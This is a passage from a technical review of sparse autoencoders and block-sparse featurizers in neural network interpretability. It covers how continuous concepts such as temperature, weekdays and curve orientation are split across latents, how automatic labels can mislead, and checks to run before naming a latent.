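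Jerpelea and Ananthram's experiment suggests that the SAE had kept most of the geometry. When they grouped its latents after training, using partial correlations between latents, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.65, closing about 70% of the gap to the BSF's 0.77. When some concepts tended to occur together, the grouped SAE's score fell to 0.59, while the BSF stayed at 0.77. Much of the advantage of blocks in this test therefore comes from grouping directions during training, which removes the need to infer from firing statistics which latents belong together.

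### The curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, offers a test on a real network. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Gorton later trained SAEs on the network and found latents that filled most of the gaps in the orientations those neurons cover.

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks and found one block that is active for curves at every orientation. As a curve in the image rotates through 360°, the block's contribution traces a closed loop. They split this loop into harmonics, which are circular components that go around a whole number of times per rotation. The components that go around once, twice and three times account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

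The loop has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but each harmonic needs a cosine and a sine, so the first three harmonics alone need six dimensions. A two-dimensional block could hold at most 59% of this variance.

Harmonics can appear in any sufficiently flexible description of a loop, so the researchers also passed a plain circle with added noise through the same block. For that circle, the second and third harmonics each held only 0.04% of the variance. The second harmonic explains why some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to two orientations 180° apart.

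Fel and colleagues conclude that the multiplicity of SAE latents is an artefact of the dictionary, not a property of the network. That seems right for the latents, but the network's own neurons also divide up the orientations. The block shows that a single smooth loop can describe the neurons' joint activity. It doesn't show that later layers use the loop as a unit, because the researchers did not intervene on it in this network.

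The block also leaves out some of the geometry by under-representing the higher harmonics. The first harmonic holds 59% of the variance in the block, compared with 44% in the network's own response to rotating curves.

### Manifolds that split between blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram's lower Grassmannian score comes partly from manifolds that no single block recovers. They trained ten BSFs that differed only in their random seed, with 256 three-dimensional blocks and *K* = 4. Segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always had a single block that recovered them well. The other shapes had one in some runs but not in others, though every manifold had one in at least one run.

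Manifolds that split nearly always did so into two blocks whose subspaces were close to perpendicular. Such a split divides the manifold by dimension, unlike shattering, which divides it by region. For example, one block could hold the circular part of a helix and another its height, so reconstructing any point would require both. The split also lacks the redundancy of dilution, because removing one of two perpendicular blocks removes its dimensions completely. If both blocks fired at every point, they could together satisfy the formal definition of capture.

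In practice, the two blocks count toward the same sparsity limit. Suppose one block holds the horizontal axis of a circle and another holds the vertical axis. If both always fire, they reconstruct the circle perfectly, and each scores 0.5 alone. If only the one with the larger norm fires, they score 0.82 together and 0.41 each. The horizontal block then fires for points near 0° and 180°, and the vertical block for points near 90° and 270°, so the circle is again partly divided by region. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that split pairs fired together more often than expected by chance, but not very often.

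Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent splitting. Raising *K* from 4 to 8 made it worse, so that every factor needed more than one block. Each input contains four factors, so *K* = 8 leaves room for two blocks per factor. Setting *K* too high therefore spreads concepts over extra units in BSFs too, so the problem is not due only to using single directions.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 split pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair began to respond to the same manifold at about the third pass through the data, and their subspaces overlapped more for a while before moving apart. This is probably because each block learns mainly from the inputs on which it fires, which reinforces its differences from the other. The researchers say they do not fully understand the process, since the two blocks would reconstruct the manifold best if they fired together.

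Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, has the encoder go through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest and skip any block whose subspace overlaps noticeably with that of one already accepted. The accepted block gets a win. Two blocks that share a manifold can then no longer each represent only part of it, so each has to learn the whole shape, and their subspaces become more alike. Once the overlap is large enough, the block with more wins excludes the other every time they compete from then on. On the data with correlated concepts, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

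Splitting may be more common in real networks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on the image models DINOv3 and CLIP and found that most features were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

### Using object labels

Chang and Krutsylo's Guided Group Featurizer (GGF) uses labels to help keep a concept in one block. It has the same architecture as a Vanilla BSF, but its training data include masks that mark where objects appear in each image. For each object category, one block starts with the strongest directions in that object's image patches. Two extra loss terms train a chosen block to reconstruct the difference between the object and its surroundings, and to fire on the object's patches.

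The main comparison used DINOv3, 75 object categories and dictionaries of 75 blocks. In three separate runs, an AI model assessed pairs of images that strongly activated the same block. It was not told which method had produced each pair. A pair counted as coherent if, in at least two of the three runs, the model judged that the marked areas shared a specific meaning, such as an object type, part or material.

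| Method | Coherent pairs |
|---|---|
| GGF | 93.4% |
| SLiCS, another method that uses labels | 83.4% |
| Vanilla BSF with the same object losses | 67.9% |
| Vanilla BSF without labels | 59.9% |

So about 40% of the pairs from an unlabelled BSF had no specific meaning in common. A dictionary of 75 blocks is very small for a model as general as DINOv3, and larger ones might do better. But the result shows that a block can have several directions without standing for one recognisable concept. When the researchers gave labels for only half the categories at a time, GGF's coherence fell to 79.9%, still higher than the 72.8% for the Vanilla BSF with object losses.

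Chang and Krutsylo also report a score called "Capture", which differs from capture of a manifold. For each object, they subtract the average activation of the surrounding patches from that of the object's patches, then measure how much of this difference one block reconstructs. With 4,096 blocks, GGF scores 42.8% and a Vanilla BSF scores 21.4%. GGF explains less of the overall variance in activations, 76.9% compared with 80.4%.

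A block can score well on this measure without representing how the object varies. Suppose each difference for dogs is the sum of a constant vector of length 5 and a perpendicular vector of length 1 that traces a circle as the dog turns. A block that reconstructs only the constant vector would have a "Capture" score of 0.96, but its R² for the circle would be 0.

On the synthetic factors, where the true contributions are known, GGF reached a per-block R² of 0.98 and the Vanilla BSF reached 0.97. GGF's training used those contributions, so its score shows that one block can hold each factor, but not that training would find such blocks without labels.

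### Groups of directions in language and robot models

Most of the evidence for BSFs comes from vision, and Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity applied directly to language would fit the data poorly. Dalili and Mahdavi tested a similar design on language models. Their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) also has signed codes and selects blocks by norm, but adds a penalty that shrinks unneeded dimensions within each block. They prove that, for a single concept spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution under this loss uses one block for nearly every point. The proof doesn't cover several concepts at once, the setting where Jerpelea and Ananthram saw splitting.

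For GPT-2, SASA had 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active at a time. It was compared with three SAE designs that had the same total number of directions (24,576) and the same number of active coordinates (120).

| Measure | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption, first letters of words (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Absorption, ten concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
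| Predicting the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Language-model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |

Absorption happens when the latents that normally represent a concept activate weakly or not at all, and other latents represent it instead. For the ten families, which include weekdays, months and countries, the test scores a whole SASA block but only individual SAE latents. This almost guarantees that an SAE does badly if it splits a family among many latents. The first-letter test treats single coordinates the same way in both methods, and SASA still did much better.

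Of these tests, predicting the family member comes closest to measuring capture. Dalili and Mahdavi selected one SASA block, or up to six SAE latents, that detected a family such as months. They then trained a simple classifier on the activations to predict which member was present. Six latents that each fire for a different day could distinguish all seven weekdays, so the test mainly penalises tiling in larger families. A high score shows that the block distinguishes the values, but not that it preserves the distances between them.

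The written explanations were less accurate for SASA, probably because one description has to cover everything a block represents. In Mistral 7B, a single SASA block held all twelve months in a ring in calendar order, but Dalili and Mahdavi identified two main blocks for the months, compared with twelve main latents in an SAE.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares BSFs with SAEs in MolmoAct2, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. SAE latents covered separate regions of the shapes that single BSF blocks contained. These SAEs had signed codes, so the result is further evidence that tiling does not require non-negative activations. But the study assigns each point to only one latent, so it can't distinguish shattering from dilution.

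The same study tested how many units it took to redirect the robot's reach from one object to another. The "share of effect" is the change these units produced, as a fraction of the change from directly replacing the model's activations.

| Where the researchers intervened | BSF blocks | Share of effect | SAE latents | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
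| Image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Target's location | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

BSFs needed fewer units in the first two cases, which made the intervention simpler to describe. But each block has three directions, and BSFs needed more directions in total to control the robot, about 6.5 compared with 3.5 for the object's name and 61 compared with 36 for the image.

### Choosing a block size

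A researcher has to choose the block size *b* before training a BSF, a choice that an SAE doesn't require. Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues compare block sizes by counting the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. The count includes which units are active, the numbers in the code, whatever the reconstruction misses, and a share of the dictionary.

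Identifying active blocks takes far fewer bits than identifying active latents. With the dictionary sizes that Dalili and Mahdavi used, naming 20 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 180 bits, while naming 120 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 1,090. But the code must include more numbers for each block as blocks get larger. For DINOv3, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions in the Grassmannian variant and one to three in the Vanilla variant. The minima were shallow, so Fel and colleagues trust the general direction of the result more than any exact block size.

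Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that blocks allowed 16 dimensions rarely had a stable rank above 4. Stable rank measures how many dimensions a block effectively uses, giving little weight to weak ones. In the robot model, blocks of the same size had an average stable rank of about 5.3, so a good block size for one model may be too small for another.

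If blocks are too small, most of the advantage over SAEs can disappear. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced SASA's blocks from six directions to two, absorption in the ten concept families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's 46.4%.

Blocks that are too large can merge separate concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three one-dimensional concepts in a single three-dimensional block. The norm of such a block shows that at least one of the three is present, but not which. Its stable rank doesn't reveal the merging either, because three independent lines can fill three dimensions as fully as a sphere does. The test that Engels and colleagues used for irreducible representations could help detect such merging.

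It is not always obvious whether a block has merged concepts. One SASA block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. The block could represent one broad concept of calendar time or four narrower ones.

One way to let block sizes adapt is to penalize unneeded dimensions, as SASA does. On synthetic data, the penalty reduced the effective dimension of blocks for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still about four times the one dimension required. Blocks for eight-dimensional concepts stayed at 7.9.

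Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions in one dictionary. The larger blocks tended to have larger norms and took up most of the budget. When they corrected for size, the one-dimensional blocks were selected too often. They calculated that the right assignment of concepts to blocks would give a lower loss than using only three-dimensional blocks, but training did not find it. Once a concept was represented by a block of the wrong size, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

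## What each regime implies about a single latent

People usually interpret an SAE's latents one at a time. They read the inputs on which a latent fires most strongly and give it a name, or have a language model do so. How much of a concept that name covers depends on how the SAE represents the concept.

### One label for four different codes

Consider again the latents for cold weather and extreme heat that Goodfire found in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose that temperatures run from 0 to 100 degrees Fahrenheit. The table shows four codes that could contain an "extreme heat" latent.

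| Code | When the latent fires | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by one latent | At every temperature, more strongly as it rises | Temperature |
| Capture by an opposite pair | Above 50 degrees, more strongly as it rises | Degrees above the midpoint |
| Shattering into five ranges | Only above 80 degrees | One range of temperatures |
| Dilution | Above about 60 degrees, alongside several others | Part of a shared response to heat |

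In all four codes, the strongest activations could come from text about temperatures near 100 degrees, so a label based on them would be "extreme heat" each time. Weaker activations distinguish the codes better. At 60 degrees, the latent from the opposite pair fires at a fifth of its maximum, while the latent from the shattered code doesn't fire.

The first code is the only one in which one latent stands for one concept, as originally hoped. It requires capture with *e* = 1 and a line that is entirely on one side of the origin. The existence of the cold-weather latent makes this code unlikely for temperature, because a single latent would cover the cold end too. In an opposite pair, it takes both latents to represent temperature.

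Under shattering, "extreme heat" is an accurate name for the latent, but it describes only one value of the temperature concept. Anyone who used this latent to find every mention of temperature would miss those in the other four-fifths of the range.

Under dilution, the label can correctly describe the inputs that activate the latent and still mislead. Goodfire notes that such labels may be "locally accurate" but miss the global structure. Several other latents respond to the same heat, so switching this one off may barely change the model's output. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use heat.

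When *e* is greater than 1, even a captured concept has no latent of its own. Each latent is one axis, and the choice of axes is arbitrary. Suppose code (a), which captures a circle with four latents, represents the days of the week and has one latent pointing at Monday. This latent's activation is 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, and 0 on the other days. If all four latents rotate by 26°, the same latent fires at 0.90 on both Monday and Tuesday and at 0.22 on Sunday and Wednesday. Its label might change from "Monday" to "start of the working week". On a circle with evenly spread points, both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error and the same L1 penalty, so the loss is no basis for preferring either label.

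### When a region is the concept one wants

A latent for one region is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who monitors a chatbot for advice about heatstroke may want a latent for extreme heat that doesn't also respond to snow. "Wednesday" is a concept in its own right as well as a position in the week. Whether a tile is also a natural unit of the model depends on what the model's later layers use.

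Gupta and colleagues call a shape continuous only if activations between the known values occur naturally and affect later layers as intermediate values of the concept would. The weekday circle did badly on both requirements. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mainly moved the activation inwards or outwards along one day's direction rather than around the circle.

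Steering at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B changed the model's response in steps, which also suggests that later layers treat activations near a day's point on the circle as that day. Time of day had its own direction, almost perpendicular to the circle, and steering along it shifted the predicted time by one to two hours. One latent per day, with other latents for the time, might therefore describe this model better than a pair of axes for the whole circle.

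Ages look more like a continuum. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted one curve through Llama's average activations for each age and another through its output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.999, but the correlation was only 0.36 for straight-line distances between the activations. Steering along the activation curve moved the model's answers through neighbouring ages in order. These results favour treating the whole range of ages as the unit, though the experiment used layer 28, where Gupta and colleagues saw smooth changes even for weekdays.

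To test whether the heat latent matches a unit that the model uses, one could steer temperature at an early layer in steps of a few degrees. The latent would match such a unit if 85 and 95 degrees had the same effect on later layers and the effect changed abruptly near 80. If every few degrees made a difference, the latent would be a piece of something larger. Bhalla and colleagues produced a smooth shift from "freezing" to "burning", which favours the larger unit, but they steered only at layer 19.

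Even if each tile is a useful concept, a list of tiles omits how they are arranged. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the positions of latents carry information that their labels lack, such as the order of the days of the week around their circle.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Researchers saw concepts spread over several latents long before they described shattering and dilution. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE for Gemma 2 2B in which one latent fires on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this kind of split a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and either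 level of detail may be useful.

Some split latents may stand for combinations of concepts. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024) discusses a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. If the model has one direction for "the" and another for mathematical prose, the SAE can learn their sum as a single latent, so that one latent is active instead of two.

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named, requires a hierarchy in which one concept always comes with another. For example, "short" always starts with "s". In another Gemma SAE, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" fired on most words that do, but not on "short". A latent for "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included a small component of "starts with S". When the researchers removed this component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability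 to name the first letter.

Researchers reproduced absorption with four synthetic concepts in perpendicular directions. The general concept was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE's latent for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present. The direction of the specific concept's latent became the sum of the two concepts' directions, so that latent alone could represent both. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss.

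| Pattern | What it assumes about the concept | Example | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattering | A range of values | Cold, mild and hot weather | Latents take turns in order as the value changes |
| Dilution | A range of values | Several latents for overlapping ranges of heat | Neighbouring values share many latents |
| Splitting | Separate subtypes, or concepts that occur together | Capital and lower-case "L" | Each latent covers a subtype, with nothing in between |
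| Absorption | A general concept and a specific one that implies it | "Starts with S" and "short" | The general latent fails on specific cases |

Some common tests cannot distinguish between these patterns. Chanin and colleagues count splits by adding latents to a simple classifier one at a time and checking whether its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises by more than 0.03. If code (b) shatters a circle into eight arcs, each new latent raises the score for detecting the circle by at least 0.067, so the test would count the shattering as an eight-way split.

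Absorption can also resemble shattering. In the synthetic example, the general and specific latents never fire together, so an Ising model would probably give them a negative coupling. The cosine between their directions is 0.71, the same as between neighbouring tiles in code (b).

The number of dimensions is a better guide for distinguishing tiling from absorption. All eight tiles of a circle lie in one plane, whereas each specific concept that absorbs a general one adds its own dimension. Gaps in firing also help. A heat latent that stops firing below 80 degrees may be a tile. If it fires at 99 and 101 degrees but not at 100, where a latent for the number 100 fires instead, absorption is more likely.

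Later papers use "absorption" in different ways. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to any latent that responds to two or more concepts, and shows that training can get stuck in such a state even though a better solution exists. The absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe is instead a solution that the loss rewards, so longer or better training would not necessarily remove it.

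### Recovering a direction and recovering an activation pattern

A latent can match a concept in its direction, in when it fires, or in both. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) shows that neither match generally implies the other. The two coincide only under particular conditions, such as when a single concept dominates each event the latent responds to.

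The synthetic example of absorption contains both kinds of mismatch. The general latent has exactly the right direction but fires on only 80% of the inputs that contain its concept. The specific latent fires on exactly the right inputs, but its direction is halfway between the two concepts' directions, so steering with it would also add the general concept.

The distinction matters for tiles too. In code (b), the 0° latent points exactly at one value of the concept but fires across a 45° arc. A label naming that value would describe the latent's direction well but its activation pattern less well. The label would therefore be more useful for steering, which depends on the direction, than for detecting the concept, which depends on the activation pattern.

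### Why dictionaries differ between training runs

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values often learn different latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is natural if concepts are manifolds, because many sets of axes or tiles describe the same shape equally well.

Their own comparison used SAEs of different designs and settings, not repeated runs of one design. Decoder directions agreed only weakly between these SAEs, and activations on random data agreed only slightly better, but activations on points from one manifold agreed strongly. They conclude that the SAEs share the geometry but not the individual latents. Some of this agreement may be easy to achieve, because when inputs vary mainly in one value, there is little else that could make the codes differ.

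Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting values. For each latent in one SAE, they checked whether each of the other SAEs had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% had a match in at most 5%. These unstable latents differed individually between runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run.

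Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic test that mixed 80 unrelated directions with 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Different runs can therefore find the same subspace but represent it with different axes.

This doesn't show that curved concepts cause the disagreement in real models. The unstable latents in GPT-2 effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, far more than a single circle or helix would. Many responded to fragments of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

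SAEs can also learn different directions for a concept that lies on a straight line. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that TopK SAEs can reconstruct such a concept perfectly with almost unrelated sets of directions. Two latents can lean away from the line on opposite sides, so their sideways contributions cancel. If each leans by 80°, each needs an activation of 2.9 to reconstruct a point at distance 1. If a second SAE uses a pair that leans by the same angle into a different dimension, the cosine between latents from the two SAEs is only 0.03.

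An L1 penalty would discourage this solution, because its total activation is 5.8, whereas a single latent along the line would need only 1. This may partly explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of latents were unstable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, compared with 5% to 12% in TopK SAEs. The unstable share in TopK SAEs rose with *K*, which fits the idea that large budgets lead to dilution, but the study did not measure it.

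### Why single latents steer weakly

Bhalla and colleagues also argue that changing one latent often fails to steer a model because it pushes the activation off the manifold. Suppose the manifold is a circle of radius 1, and we try to move an activation from 0° to 90° by adding the 90° latent. Adding it with a strength of 1 moves the activation only to 45° and leaves it 1.41 from the centre. Reaching 80° takes a strength of 5.7 and leaves it 5.8 from the centre. No strength reaches 90°, because the activation keeps its original component along the 0° latent. Staying on the circle requires lowering the 0° latent while raising the 90° latent.

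Two steering results support this argument indirectly, since neither comes from steering a single SAE latent. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations in a straight line from one day or age to another, probability jumped between values that were not neighbours and sometimes went to unrelated words. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that straight-line steering took a model's predictions far from the intended distribution, while steering along the manifold kept them closer. A more direct test would compare single latents for straight and curved concepts. If curvature is the problem, they should steer much better along a line such as temperature than around a circle of hues.

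Poor choice of latents may also explain weak steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) chose latents using labelled datasets instead of descriptions written by a language model. SAE steering then worked much better than an earlier benchmark had reported, though still not as well as prompting. Since the SAE's latents need not change, at least some of the earlier weakness probably came from the descriptions.

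Suppressing a single latent may also have little effect if other latents are redundant with it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three latents with nearly perpendicular directions in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Suppressing any one alone left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three could replace the content with placeholders, which a strict test detected in 7 of 72 outputs. The same test detected placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 outputs when the researchers disturbed the activations by a similar amount in random directions. A diluted concept might behave this way, but they did not show that the three latents belong to one manifold.

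### Why automatic labels mislead

Experiments show directly that a latent's label can mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a latent in Qwen whose strongest inputs suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". At one strength, the voice of a contemplative philosopher replaced the disclaimers in Qwen's outputs, although only a minority of the outputs were fully coherent. Steering a similar latent in Gemma 2 2B replaced the disclaimer more cleanly, with a collective "we". Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of the latents could still score well, even though few of the latents reappeared between runs.

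Bhalla and colleagues argue that a latent from a manifold makes sense only as part of its group, so a label for it alone will either miss the concept or describe one that isn't there. The temperature latents illustrate this, but none of these studies compares how accurate labels are for captured, shattered and diluted concepts. Absorption can also produce misleading labels without any manifold, as the "starts with S" latent shows.

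Tiles may be easier to describe than whole concepts, since Dalili and Mahdavi got more accurate explanations for single latents than for blocks. But it is a mistake to treat a latent described as "extreme heat" as the model's whole representation of temperature.

### What to check before naming a latent

Good reconstruction does not make these checks unnecessary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on 3,200 synthetic concepts, each with a single direction. Three common designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. For a concept that may be continuous, the following checks would catch most of the mistakes described here:

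1. **Plot the latent's activation against the concept's value.** Include weak activations and values between the obvious ones. For temperature, this means 60 and 75 degrees as well as 0 and 100.
2. **Find the other latents that respond to the concept.** Plot them on the same axis to see whether they take turns, overlap or fire throughout. If several are involved, work out what the group represents before naming its members.
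3. **Look for missed cases.** Train a simple classifier for the concept on the original activations, then read the inputs that it detects but the latent doesn't. A gap at one end of the range suggests a tile, and scattered gaps suggest absorption.
4. **Steer at several strengths, with the latent alone and with its group.** Read the outputs as well as scoring them, and compare them with the effect of random directions. This matters most if the name will guide attempts to change the model's behaviour.
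5. **Train the SAE again from different starting values.** If the latent doesn't return, check whether the new dictionary has a group that spans the same subspace.

The name should then match what the latent does. "Fires above about 80 degrees" is less elegant than "extreme heat", but it lets the next user see where the latent will stop working.
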